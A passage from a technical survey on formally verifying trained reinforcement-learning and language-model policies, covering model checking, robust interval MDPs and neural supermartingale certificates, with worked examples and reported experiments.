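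Vinzent and colleagues tested the method on 32 problems about stacking blocks, sliding tiles and delivering packages, using networks with two hidden layers of up to 64 neurons each. Within limits of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory, it completed 16. For one policy that moves four blocks, it took about two hours to show that the worst-case risk is between 0.17 and 0.19. The risk was at least 0.95 in ten of the completed problems and below 0.17 in none, so the method has mostly shown that policies are unsafe. For ten of the unfinished problems, it established only that the risk is between 0.1 and 1.

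They also translated the networks into the input languages of five general model checkers, including PRISM and Storm. Storm solved one problem, and the other four solved none. This test does not cover Gross and Spieker's approach, which keeps the network outside the model and runs it once per state. However, that approach has to list every reachable state.

### Too many states

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables in the model. The Avoidance game has one agent and two moving obstacles on a five-by-five grid. Each can occupy any of the 25 cells, so the game has 25³ = 15,625 states. Adding three more obstacles would increase this to 244 million. If the time per state stayed the same, building the chain would take about eight months instead of 22 minutes.

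Model checkers can shrink a model by storing it more compactly or by reducing its number of states. Volk and colleagues demonstrate both methods on Orchard, a children's game in which players roll a die and try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. The model has 22,469 states and 44,954 transitions. A decision diagram, which stores repeated patterns only once, represents the transitions with 946 nodes. Merging states that behave identically removes 95% of them.

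These savings depend on regularity, which a trained policy may lack. Apples and pears are interchangeable under the rules of Orchard, but if a network treats them differently, the checker can no longer merge the corresponding states. Even the optimal policy that Storm computed for the game was irregular because it broke ties arbitrarily, and a decision tree for it needed 15 layers.

### States the policy cannot see

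A robot often has only a camera image, which may not show whether there is ice ahead. The standard model of this situation is a partially observable MDP, in which the policy receives an observation instead of the state. Volk and colleagues note that verification over all policies is then undecidable in general, because the best policy may need to remember everything it has seen.

Checking one given policy can be much easier. If the network reacts only to the current observation, its action in each state is still fixed, and the induced chain has the same states as before. If our robot cannot tell its two squares apart, it has to pick the same action, or the same mixture of actions, on both. The modeller still has to know the hidden states and their probabilities, even though the policy receives only observations.

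Policies with memory are harder to check. A recurrent network carries a list of numbers from one step to the next, and the model's state has to include that list. Each position on the floor then becomes a separate state for every possible list, so the chain can become enormous or infinite. Gross and Spieker therefore exclude policies with memory.

### Language models as policies

The same construction works for a language model that picks actions. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025), a program turns each state into a prompt, and another reads an action from the model's reply. Storm then checks the resulting chain.

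The experiments covered five small open language models and three simple tasks. On Frozen Lake, a four-by-four grid of slippery ice with holes, a conventionally trained policy fell into the water with probability 0.18. Four of the language models fell in with probability between 0.96 and 0.98. The fifth, Mistral, never fell in, but only because it stayed within four squares and so could not reach the goal, which is six moves from the start. These scores are weak evidence about today's much stronger models, but long running times will probably remain a problem. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, needed more than four hours for a chain of 17 states.

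The chain leaves out much of what makes a language model agent useful. Each prompt contains only the current state, so the agent has no conversation history or memory of earlier attempts. Fixed random seeds make the model give the same reply to the same prompt, but in ordinary use its replies vary. The result also depends on the exact wording of the prompt and on the program that reads the replies, which substitutes a default action when it finds no valid one. An agent that browses the web is even harder to verify this way, because nobody has a finite MDP of the web.

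*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker et al., 2026) takes another approach and models the text itself, with each partial output as a state and each possible next token (a word or part of a word) as a transition. Because the text only gets longer, the chain has no loops, and a single backward pass gives the exact probability without having to decide when to stop iterating. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) also describes language models as Markov chains in PRISM's modeling language.

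Such a chain keeps the history that the other approach discards, but it grows extremely fast. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token texts. Spieker et al. therefore prune transitions and restore those with the greatest effect on the result. They build a separate chain for each input, so each verdict covers only one input. They then combine the verdicts into a curve that shows what fraction of a population of inputs passes.

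### When the probabilities are wrong or change

Suppose the floor gets wetter, so that a "fast" step now ends in a fall with probability 0.04 and leaves the robot in place with probability 0.06. The robot's chance of success drops from 0.957 to (0.90/0.94)² ≈ 0.917, so the claim for ρ = 0.95 is now false.

If only the transition probabilities change, the checker can solve the new equations without running the network again, because the states and the policy's actions don't change. This also holds for the hardware faults that Bacci and Parker study if actions start to stick more often. If a change makes new states reachable, such as when a robot can now slide sideways onto a third square, the network must be queried in those states, because the old chain contains no information about what the policy does there.

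Even small errors in a model's probabilities can matter. With a fair die, the best possible chance of winning Orchard is 0.63. When Volk and colleagues let the probability of each face differ from 1/6 by up to 1/36, the best chance ranged from 0.43 to 0.80. Errors of that size affected the chance of winning far more than how well the player chose the fruit.

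## Interval and robust models: guarantees when the probabilities are known only within bounds

A verifier can allow for errors in a model's probabilities by checking the policy against every set of probabilities that the evidence leaves open and reporting the worst result. Suppose that measurements of the slippery floor support only these ranges for a "fast" step:

| Outcome | Earlier value | Lower bound | Upper bound |
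|---|---|---|---|
| advances | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| stays put | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| falls | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

A model with bounds like these is an interval MDP. A robust MDP generalizes this by allowing an uncertainty set of any shape, such as one that limits the total error across all the outcomes of an action. If the bounds come from data, the guarantee holds with confidence 1 − δ.

Suilen and colleagues describe a robust MDP as a game. The agent picks the actions, and an imaginary opponent called nature picks probabilities from the uncertainty set to make the agent do as badly as possible. A guarantee that holds against the worst choice also holds for the true probabilities, as long as they are in the set.

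Once a trained policy has fixed the agent's actions, nature is the only player left. If nature can choose the probabilities separately in each state, the game is an ordinary MDP in which those choices take the place of actions, as Grand-Clément (2026) shows in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes: An Introduction Using Convex Optimization and Game Theory*. The usual algorithms therefore need only a small change.

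### Robust value iteration

Where ordinary value iteration averages over a state's possible next states, robust value iteration takes the lowest average that the uncertainty set allows:

*V*ₖ₊₁(*s*) = min Σ *p*(*s*′) · *V*ₖ(*s*′), over all *p* in the uncertainty set for *s* and the policy's action there.

If *V* is the probability of reaching an unsafe state, nature wants it high, and the minimum becomes a maximum.

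Each update contains a small optimisation problem, which for intervals requires only sorting:

1. Rank the possible next states from the lowest value to the highest.
2. Give each one its lower bound.
3. Hand out the remaining probability in order of rank, filling each state to its upper bound before moving to the next.

On the second square, the ranking is fallen (value 0), second square, goal (value 1). The lower bounds add up to 0.90, so 0.10 remains. The fallen state takes 0.04 of it and reaches its limit of 0.05. Staying put takes the other 0.06 and reaches 0.10. Nothing is left for the goal, which keeps 0.85. The ranking on the first square has the same order, so the worst-case probabilities are the same there, and the equations from the exact model give

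*x*₂ = 0.85/0.90 ≈ 0.944 and *x*₁ = (0.85/0.90)² ≈ 0.892.

The guarantee drops from 0.957 to 0.892. Ranking the states in the opposite order gives the best case, 0.979. For a threshold of 0.95, the verdict is now "unknown", because the true probability could be above or below that.

In return, the guarantee still holds despite some errors and changes in the probabilities. The wetter floor in the earlier example has probabilities inside the intervals, so the claim of at least 0.892 is still true, whereas the claim for ρ = 0.95 failed.

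The gap between the worst and best cases grows with the length of the run. If the robot had to cross 20 such squares, the exact model would give 0.64 and the interval model a range from 0.32 to 0.81.

To search for a good policy instead of checking a given one, the algorithm also maximises over actions. The policy it finds may differ from the one that is best under the estimated probabilities. In the exact model, "slow" was better than "fast", by 0.967 to 0.957. But if the probability that "slow" advances the robot could be as low as 0.55, and the probability that it makes the robot fall as high as 0.04, its guarantee is (0.55/0.59)² ≈ 0.869, and "fast" is the better choice.

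In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui found that robustness added practically nothing to the computing time. They considered intervals a potentially very poor description of statistical error because intervals can make the result too pessimistic. They preferred sets that contain every distribution under which the observed data would be reasonably likely. Intervals nonetheless have better software support. In their 2024 survey, Suilen and colleagues found that both PRISM and Storm could check interval MDPs, but that general tools for sets of other shapes were scarce.

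Robust value iteration has the same stopping problem as ordinary value iteration. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) presents a method whose precision is known at any point in the calculation and which works for many shapes of uncertainty set.

Many methods also require that a transition be possible under all of nature's choices or under none. Suilen and colleagues build this rule into their definition of an interval MDP, which gives every existing transition a lower bound above zero. Without the rule, the interval for staying put could go up to 1 and the other two could start at 0. Nature could then hold the robot on the first square forever, and the guarantee would be zero.

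### Independent and linked probabilities

The calculation above used the worst probabilities for each square independently of the other. An uncertainty set that allows this is called rectangular because it contains every combination of values from the separate ranges, just as a rectangle contains every combination of positions along its width and height.

Interval MDPs are (*s*,*a*)-rectangular, the strictest form of rectangularity, because each state-action pair has its own independent range. In an *s*-rectangular set, only the states are independent, so the risks of "fast" and "slow" on the same square could be linked. This link makes no difference to a policy that always takes the same action in a given state. If the policy randomises, it can matter whether nature sees the action before choosing the probabilities. In an example from Suilen and colleagues, the agent can secure an expected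 reward of 75 if nature chooses first, but only 55 if nature sees the action.

Links between the probabilities in different states have a larger effect. Suppose the two squares are on the deck of a ship and share a fixed amount of water, so more water on one means less on the other. The two probabilities of a fall therefore always add up to 0.06, and each is between 0.01 and 0.05. The probability of staying put is 0.08 on both squares. This set of probabilities is not rectangular, because if the probability of a fall is 0.05 on the first square, it must be 0.01 on the second.

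Wherever the water lies, the robot succeeds with probability at least 0.935. An interval model ignores the link between the two squares' risks and lets both be 0.05 at once, which reduces the guarantee to 0.894. Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, warn that treating states as unrelated can be highly conservative. They propose a compromise in which a shared set of uncertain factors determines the probabilities in all states.

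The reason for ignoring links between states is computational. Robust value iteration works on one state at a time, so it cannot enforce a condition that involves two states. Checking a given policy takes polynomial time for convex rectangular sets but is NP-hard for general sets, even convex ones.

Grand-Clément's proof uses road maps in which the states are towns and nature chooses the probability that a traveller takes each road. The probabilities of the roads into each town must also add up to 1, which links the states. The traveller earns a reward on each visit to the home town, so nature's worst choice is to delay every return as long as possible. The longest delay it can force every time is a round trip that visits every other town once. Deciding whether a map allows such a trip is NP-complete, so finding the traveller's worst-case reward is at least as hard.

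If the uncertainty set is a short list of complete environments, such as five warehouses where a robot might work, the verifier can handle links between probabilities by checking the policy in each environment separately and reporting the lowest result.

Finding the best policy can be harder than checking one. If the uncertainty set is only *s*-rectangular, the best policy may have to randomise, and Grand-Clément shows that the probabilities it needs can be irrational even in very simple models. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) proves that, for sets bounded by linear constraints, an algorithm using polynomial memory can decide whether some policy reaches a given discounted reward. This result leaves open whether polynomial time is enough.

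### Probabilities that change during a run

The game against nature has two versions. Under static uncertainty, nature fixes the probabilities once, before the run starts, as with a floor that stays the same but that nobody has measured exactly. Under dynamic uncertainty, nature can pick new probabilities at every step. This version describes a non-stationary environment, such as a floor that gets wetter and drier while the robot is crossing it.

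For independent state-action sets, the static and dynamic guarantees are the same, even though nature has more freedom in the dynamic case, which could only weaken the guarantee. Suilen and colleagues credit this result to Iyengar. Nilim and El Ghaoui independently proved it for discounted rewards, which count for less the later they arrive.

The two-square example shows why. Robust value iteration chooses the probabilities afresh in each round, so the bound of 0.892 already allows for changes at every step. Changing them never helps nature, because the worst probabilities on either square are 0.85 for advancing, 0.10 for staying and 0.05 for falling, whatever has happened so far. A static nature can choose these at the start and keep them, which also reduces the robot's chance to exactly 0.892.

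The guarantee therefore holds whether the floor gets steadily wetter, alternates between wet and dry, or becomes slippery from the robot's own footprints. The proof assumes only that every probability stays within its interval at every step, so it requires no model of how the floor changes and no limit on how fast it changes.

By the same reasoning, the earlier range of 0.40 to 0.80 for Badings's drone still holds if the wind probabilities differ between the two half-hours, because more strong wind and less weak wind is always the worst case, however far the drone has flown.

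Besides independence, the result has several premises:

- **No deadline.** With a deadline, the worst choice may depend on how much time is left, so a changing nature can do more harm than a fixed one. For discounted rewards, Nilim and El Ghaoui proved that this gap shrinks geometrically as the horizon grows. The two-square robot has no gap even with a deadline, because the ranking of its next states never changes. Its guarantee for reaching the goal within four steps is 0.889, compared with 0.955 in the exact model.
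- **No memory.** The policy must act on the current state alone. Grand-Clément gives an example in which one of two actions leads to a good state and nature decides which. If that decision is permanent, a policy with memory can try one action, see what happens and choose correctly from then on. If nature can decide again each time, the policy can do no better than pick at random.
- **A visible state.** Suilen and colleagues report that the two versions can differ when the agent observes only part of the state.

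Where the two versions differ, the dynamic bound is the safer one to use, since it also covers an environment that never changes.

The theorem for discounted rewards does not apply directly to reach-avoid probabilities, which involve no discounting. Suilen and colleagues cite *On the complexity of model checking interval-valued discrete time Markov chains* (Chen, Han and Kwiatkowska, 2013) for a similar result about the probability of reaching a target. *Reachability in Parametric Interval Markov Chains using Constraints* (2017) also proves that fixing the probabilities once and choosing them at every step give the same answer. Both results concern interval Markov chains, which is what an interval MDP becomes once a policy is fixed.

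When parameters are linked across states, the guarantee can depend heavily on whether they stay fixed during a run. On the ship's deck, the robot's guaranteed chance of success is 0.935 if the water stays in place during a run. If the ship rolls, the water may be under the robot on the first square and again on the second. The guaranteed chance then falls to 0.894, the same as if the parameters were not linked.

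Grand-Clément proves the general result that if nature can change the probabilities at every step and sees the current state before choosing, a link between states does not improve on the guarantee for independent states. The link still helps somewhat if nature has to choose before seeing where the robot is. The guarantee is then 0.898, because the water might lie under the wrong square when the robot has stayed put. An analyst who relies on a link to claim 0.935 is therefore also claiming that the environment will not change during a run.

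Nilim and El Ghaoui also point out a weakness in how people obtain the sets. The sets are much easier to derive from data if the process is not changing, so people estimate them under that assumption and then let the probabilities vary within them. The calculation covers every change inside the sets but cannot show that future changes will stay inside.

### Intervals for continuous states

Intervals are also useful when the probabilities are known exactly for every state. When a method groups continuous states into regions, the probability of the next event usually differs from state to state within a region. An interval from the lowest to the highest value covers all of these probabilities.

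Such a model relies on dynamic uncertainty even if the environment never changes. The system may be at a different point each time it returns to a region, so the model must allow different probabilities on each visit.

In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) apply this idea to trained policies that randomise. Their 2020 method split regions until the network picked a single action throughout each one. Splitting cannot achieve this for a randomised policy, because its action probabilities usually vary continuously with the state. The environment in the 2022 paper is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the policy. The specification requires the probability of a failure within *k* steps to be below a threshold from every starting state.

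The method builds an interval MDP outwards from the starting states:

1. Enclose the current set of states in a simple shape, such as a rectangle or an octagon.
2. Find the lowest and highest score that the network gives to each action anywhere in that shape. An optimiser does this exactly, using a yes-or-no variable for whether each ReLU neuron is on.
3. Turn the scores into probabilities. An action's highest possible probability combines its own highest score with the lowest scores of its rivals, and its lowest probability does the reverse.
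4. If the gap between an action's lowest and highest probabilities exceeds a chosen limit, split the shape in two and repeat steps 2 and 3 on each piece.
5. For each piece and each action, compute a new shape that contains every possible next state.
6. Add the pieces and their probability intervals to the model, then continue from the new shapes until the horizon is reached.

PRISM then computes the highest probability of failure, with nature choosing both the piece and the probabilities at every step.

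As an example of step 3, suppose the network's score for "hit the ball" is between 1 and 2 and its score for "wait" is between 0 and 1. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials. The probability of hitting is then at least *e*/(*e* + *e*) = 0.5 and at most *e*²/(*e*² + 1) ≈ 0.88. The true range may be narrower, because the two extreme scores used in each bound might occur at different points in the region.

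To save time, the method first samples 1,000 points in a shape to decide whether and where to split it. The sampling does not affect soundness, because the optimiser computes the final intervals.

Bacci and Parker prove that the result is an upper bound on the true probability of failure. They have no matching lower bound, so if the result is above the threshold, the policy may be unsafe or the regions may just be too coarse.

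They tested the method on three tasks. A paddle has to keep a ball bouncing, a car must not run into the car ahead, and a pendulum must stay in a range from which it can return upright. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. "Merging" in the table means the method reuses an earlier shape whenever a new one fits inside it, which makes the model smaller but less precise.

| Task | Steps | Shape | Limit on interval width | Merging | Bound on failure | Minutes |
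|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, narrow range of starts | 20 | rectangle | 0.1 | yes | 0 | 1 |
| Ball, wide range of starts | 20 | rectangle | 0.1 | yes | 0.63 | 30 |
| Ball, wide range of starts | 20 | octagon | 0.1 | yes | 0 | 33 |
| Car | 7 | rectangle | 0.5 | yes | 0.62 | 29 |
| Car | 7 | octagon | 0.5 | yes | 0.12 | 30 |
| Car | 7 | octagon | 0.33 | yes | 0.078 | 60 |
| Car | 7 | octagon | 0.33 | no | 0.031 | 152 |
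| Pendulum | 6 | rectangle | 0.5 | yes | 0.057 | 71 |

The rows for the car all describe the same task, but their bounds range from 0.031 to 0.62, so at least 0.58 of the highest bound is an artefact of the coarse regions. For the ball, switching from rectangles to octagons turned a useless bound into a proof that no failure can occur within 20 steps. On the car, shapes tailored to the policy's decision boundaries did no better than octagons, and with merging and the tighter width limit they did worse, giving a bound of 0.47 compared with 0.078 for octagons.

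The horizons are short, typically the longest the method could handle in three hours, and most of that time went into building the model. Tighter intervals need more regions, and the largest model for the car had about 24,000 states even though the task has only a few variables.

Part of the pessimism comes from the intervals themselves. Suppose a gust pushes a drone left or right, each with probability 0.5. A push to the left takes it into region A or B, and a push to the right takes it into C or D, depending on exactly where it starts. The probability of reaching each region therefore lies between 0 and 0.5. If A and B are unsafe, the true risk is 0.5. But the interval model allows a probability of 0.5 for both A and B at once, for a total risk of 1.

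*Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) avoids this by grouping regions into clusters. One of its models gives the cluster of A and B a fixed probability of 0.5 and lets nature choose only between the two regions. The paper proves that, for the same regions, this always gives guarantees at least as tight as an interval MDP's.

Bacci and Parker's intervals cover differences in the policy's behaviour within a region. They don't allow for changes in the environment, because the equations of motion are exact. The ball in their model loses 10% of its energy at each bounce. If a softer floor made it lose 15%, the ball could reach states outside the computed shapes, and the proof would no longer apply. To cover the softer floor, the modeller would have to allow a range of energy losses in step 5, which would make the shapes larger and the bound on failure weaker.

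## Supermartingale certificates: proofs for continuous states and random disturbances

Interval models of a continuous system grow with every step of the horizon, and Bacci and Parker used horizons of at most 20 steps. A certificate is a function that assigns a number to each state. It avoids this growth because the proof only requires checking how that number changes over a single step. If the check succeeds at every state, the guarantee covers runs of any length.

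Supermartingale certificates adapt two tools from control theory, Lyapunov functions and barrier functions, which both assign a number to each state. A Lyapunov function's value falls at every step, so a deterministic system must move towards its resting point. A barrier function is used to prove that a system stays safe. If the system starts at a low value, the value never rises, and all unsafe states have high values, then the system cannot reach them. Random disturbances break both arguments because they can raise the value. The stochastic version therefore requires only that the value fall on average, and it gives unsafe states values so high that the system is unlikely to reach them.

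### The reach-avoid supermartingale

A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its current value, like the fortune of a gambler in a fair or unfavourable game. Žikelić and colleagues introduced the version for reach-avoid specifications. It is a continuous function *V* of the state that meets four conditions:

- *V* is never negative.
- *V* is at most 1 in every starting state.
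- *V* is at least 1/(1 − ρ) in every unsafe state.
- From every state outside the target where *V* is below 1/(1 − ρ), the expected value after the next step is at most *V* − ε, for some fixed ε above zero.

If such a function exists, then from every starting state the policy has a probability of at least ρ of reaching the target without first entering an unsafe state, with no time limit. The function's value in unsafe states must be at least 20 for ρ = 0.95 and at least 100 for ρ = 0.99.

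The proof is short. Write λ for 1/(1 − ρ).

1. Follow *V* along a run, and stop when the run enters the target or *V* reaches λ. If the run stopped in the target, replace the final value with 0. If *V* reached λ, record exactly λ, even if *V* jumped higher. Neither replacement raises the value.
2. The average recorded value over all possible runs starts at 1 or less, and by the fourth condition it never rises.
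3. Suppose a fraction *q* of the runs has reached λ by some time. Those runs alone contribute *q*λ to the average, and no run contributes less than 0. So *q*λ is at most 1, and *q* is at most 1/λ = 1 − ρ. A run has to reach λ to enter an unsafe state, so at most this fraction does so before reaching the target.
4. Every step before a run stops lowers the average by at least ε, and the total drop cannot exceed 1. The expected number of steps is therefore at most 1/ε, so a run stops with probability 1.
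5. The runs that do not stop at λ have to stop in the target, and they make up at least a fraction ρ.

Without ε, the fourth step fails and a run could wander forever. The certificate is then a stochastic barrier function, which proves only that the system is unlikely to enter the unsafe set. The method also cannot prove ρ = 1 when there is an unsafe set, because 1/(1 − ρ) would be infinite.

### A certificate checked by hand

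For the robot that always picks "fast" on the two slippery squares, the following values form a certificate for ρ = 0.95:

| State | *V* | Expected next value | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| first square | 1 | 0.90 · 0.5 + 0.08 · 1 + 0.02 · 20 = 0.93 | 0.07 |
| second square | 0.5 | 0.90 · 0 + 0.08 · 0.5 + 0.02 · 20 = 0.44 | 0.06 |
| goal | 0 | (target) | |
| fallen | 20 | (unsafe) | |

The value drops by at least 0.06 on both squares, so ε = 0.06 and the robot succeeds with probability at least 0.95. Model checking gave the exact probability as 0.957. The certificate also shows that the average run lasts at most 1/0.06, or about 17 steps, though the true average is just over two.

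Finding the values is harder than checking them, which takes two lines of arithmetic. Dividing them by 20 gives 0.05 and 0.025, which are upper bounds on the chance of a fall from each square (the true chances are 0.043 and 0.022). *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (Abate, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) uses the function in this scaled form, with a value of at least 1 on the bad states, so the value at any other state bounds the probability of ever reaching them. Better values could prove any threshold below the exact probability of avoiding a fall, but not 0.96, which is above it.

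### Training a certificate

Nobody can write down such a function for a policy with thousands of weights, so researchers train a second neural network to serve as *V*. A learner proposes a candidate and a verifier tries to prove that it meets the conditions:

1. Train a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning. Then train the candidate certificate, with a penalty at every sampled state where it violates a condition.
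2. Divide the state space into small cells.
3. Bound the candidate's output over each cell that overlaps the starting or unsafe set, by pushing intervals through the network as in deterministic reachability analysis. Check the conditions for those sets.
4. At the centre of each cell outside the target, bound the expected next value from above. To do this, divide the possible disturbances into cells too, find an upper bound on the next value of *V* for each one, and weight it by the probability of that cell.
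5. Check that the result lies below the lowest value of *V* in the cell by a margin wide enough to cover every other state in the cell.
6. If all the checks succeed, stop with a proof. Otherwise, split the failing cells or add the violating states to the training data, and repeat.

The margin in step 5 comes from Lipschitz constants. A function with Lipschitz constant *L* changes its output by at most *L* times the change in its input. Let *L*_f, *L*_π and *L*_V be the constants of the dynamics, the policy and the certificate. Moving the current state by a distance τ then changes the expected next value by at most τ*K*, where

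*K* = *L*_V · *L*_f · (*L*_π + 1).

The term *L*_π + 1 appears because a state influences its successor both directly and through the action. If *L*_V is 10 and the other two constants are 1, *K* is 20, and the margin is 0.2 in cells that extend 0.01 from their centres. A certificate that falls by only 0.1 per step may be valid, but the verifier cannot prove it until the cells are less than half as large.

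The learner estimates expected values by sampling, so the estimates can be wrong, but the proof depends only on the verifier. If the loop reaches its time limit, the verdict is "unknown".

This approach can handle the unbounded noise that reachability analysis could not, because the expected value weights each outcome by its probability. For the cart on the track, an error of 60 standard deviations adds practically nothing to the expected value, even if *V* is a million at the end of the track.

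### From stability to reach-avoid

The loop was first used to prove stability, meaning that the system eventually enters a given region and stays there. In *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) used a simpler certificate, which must fall by at least ε on average at each step outside the region. It proves that the system reaches the region with probability 1, in an expected time of at most *V*/ε, where *V* is the certificate's value at the starting state. They assume that no disturbance can carry the system back out of the region.

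The goal has to be a region because noise usually prevents a system from settling at a point. Suppose a cart halves its distance *x* to a mark each step and then picks up a random error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 cm. With *V* = *x*², the expected next value is *x*²/4 + 1. This is less than *x*² only if the cart is more than about 1.2 cm from the mark. Closer in, the noise makes *V* increase on average.

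Lechner and colleagues tested the method on a simple linear system and an inverted pendulum, each with two state variables and a neural network policy. The loop found a valid certificate for the linear system after four rounds and for the pendulum after two.

A stability certificate has no unsafe set, but a reach-avoid guarantee can be read from it afterwards. Scale it so that it is at most 1 on the starting states, and see how high it is on the unsafe ones. Žikelić and colleagues compared this shortcut with training for both goals at once, with a time limit of three hours:

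| Task | Stability certificate, scaled afterwards | Reach-avoid certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Collision avoidance | failed | 90.4% |

The percentages are the highest thresholds proved. In these runs, the learner adjusted the policy as well as the certificate. A second experiment started from policies with very little training. With the policy held fixed, the method found no certificate for any of the three tasks. When the learner could change the policy, the method proved 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum. These failures could mean either that the policy was unsafe or that the search was too weak. The successes mostly concern policies that the learner changed until it could certify them, which is easier than verifying a fixed policy.

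### Thresholds close to 1

A threshold near 90% would be unacceptable for most safety-critical systems, and higher thresholds are much harder to prove. The certificate must be at most 1 on the starting states and at least 1/(1 − ρ) on the unsafe states, so it has to rise more steeply when the threshold ρ is higher or the two sets are closer together. A steeper certificate has a larger Lipschitz constant, which forces the verifier to use smaller cells.

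Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train the network to output the logarithm of *V* instead. The starting states then need a value of at most 0 and the unsafe states a value of at least ln(1/(1 − ρ)). If the two sets are 0.5 apart, the smallest possible Lipschitz constants are:

| Threshold ρ | Standard certificate | Logarithmic certificate |
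|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18 | 4.6 |
| 0.99 | 198 | 9.2 |
| 0.9999 | 19,998 | 18.4 |
| 0.999999 | 1,999,998 | 27.6 |

The exponential of a logarithmic certificate is an ordinary certificate, so the same theorem applies, but the logarithmic form can be checked on larger cells. A standard certificate that is very steep near the unsafe set needs a wide margin on every cell, including those where it is almost flat. On the logarithmic scale, the margin is a percentage of the local value, so flat areas need only a small margin. In a numerical example from the paper, the cells are more than 60 times wider in each dimension.

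The paper also tightens the Lipschitz bounds. The usual method multiplies the largest amplification factors of the layers, which assumes that the same signal receives all of them. In a small example network, the first layer amplifies by up to 5 and the second by up to 2, which gives a bound of 10. But the second layer applies its factor of 2 to the neuron that is less sensitive to the input. Tracking which neuron each factor applies to, and accounting for how ReLU neurons behave, reduces the bound to 4, the network's exact Lipschitz constant.

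Badings and colleagues ran both versions with a limit of 30 minutes and ten random seeds per task, and counted a task as failed if three or more seeds ran out of time. The table gives the highest threshold proved and the average time, without the initial training of the policy:

| Task | State variables | Standard certificate | Logarithmic, with better bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 99.9% in 699 s | 99.9999% in 42 s |
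| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | failed at 80% | 99.9999% in 175 s |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 80% in 721 s | 99.9999% in 137 s |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 80% in 252 s | 99.9999% in 137 s |
| Triple integrator | 3 | failed at 90% | 99.9999% in 454 s |
| Planar robot | 3 | failed at 80% | 99.99% in 400 s |

For two variables, the higher threshold adds surprisingly little time. The learner again changes the policy along the way. The method also worked with policies from four other training algorithms, although no single group of settings suited every task. Policies trained for longer tended to take more time to verify.

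### Long tasks in pieces

*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) derives a higher guarantee from the same certificate. The proof above uses only the fact that the average value starts at 1 or less, but the average also decreases in the time it takes to fail. The two-square robot cannot fall before its first step, after which the average is 0.93, so its risk of falling is at most 0.93/20. This raises the guarantee from 0.95 to 0.9535.

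The gain is larger when the system moves in small steps. If the average shrinks by a factor γ per step and the system needs at least *N* steps to reach an unsafe state, the guarantee becomes

1 − γᴺ/λ instead of 1 − 1/λ.

For one navigation task, the paper estimates that a 99.9% guarantee requires a certificate value of about 100 on the unsafe states, compared with 1,000 under the old bound.

The task is to cross a square of nine rooms from one corner to the opposite one without touching a wall, while random noise disturbs every step. A single policy for the whole route sometimes hit a wall, and the learner-verifier loop found no certificate for it. The algorithm therefore split the route into shorter trips between rooms, each with its own policy, certificate and four-hour limit on computation. Since each guarantee holds from every state in its starting area, a trip can begin wherever the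 previous one ended, and the probabilities multiply. The best route has three trips, with guarantees of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, which give an overall guarantee of 33%.

A guarantee of 33% is far too low for a real robot. The bound is probably pessimistic, since none of the plotted runs of the combined policy touched a wall, but the proof guarantees nothing higher. Splitting a long task into pieces makes it possible to verify, but the slack in each piece's bound multiplies.

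### Continuous time

The certificates so far check the system only at discrete steps. A drone that is safe at every tenth of a second could still clip a wall in between. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, remove this gap for systems that follow a stochastic differential equation. The state drifts at a rate *f* and also receives continuous random shaking of strength *g*. With one state variable and a certificate that does not depend on time, the average rate of change of *V* is

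*f* · *V*′ + ½ · *g*² · *V*″.

The first term is the slope of *V* times the drift. The second appears only because of the noise. Where *V* curves upwards, equal pushes left and right raise it on average. The certificate requires this rate to be negative, instead of requiring an expected drop per step.

The paper also uses a second pair of levels, inside the target, to guarantee that the system stays in the target after reaching it. Unlike most of the work above, it holds the policy fixed. Verifying a neural network policy on a pendulum took an average of 3.2 attempts, at 14.9 seconds per attempt. A two-variable system with a simple linear policy took an average of 11.2 attempts, at 21.1 seconds per attempt.

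The theory allows the dynamics, the target and the unsafe set to vary with time if the model specifies in advance how they change. Time then becomes another input to the certificate, so verification requires more computation. Neither experiment uses this option. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-like Conditions for Continuous-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) studies the converse question of when a system that meets its specification is guaranteed to have a certificate.

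### Other ways to find and check certificates

The value function that reinforcement learning computes for a policy is very similar to a certificate. It gives the expected total of future rewards from each state, with a reward *t* steps away multiplied by γᵗ, for some γ below 1. Suppose the reward is 1 per step at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and the policy always reaches the goal eventually and stays there. The value then rises on average as the system approaches the goal. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that subtracting the value from its maximum, 1/(1 − γ), gives a valid certificate if the expected time to the goal has an upper limit *H*.

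This could replace the search for a certificate with a calculation that many training algorithms already perform. The result covers much richer specifications than reach-avoid, such as repeatedly returning to a charger, but only if they hold with probability 1. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) treats the same class of specifications. The experiments use a small grid world and solve for the value function exactly. A learned value function would contain errors, and the margin for them may be tiny. The guaranteed drop per step is (1 − γ)γᴴ⁻¹, which for γ = 0.99 is 0.0037 if *H* is 100 and 0.0000004 if *H* is 1,000.

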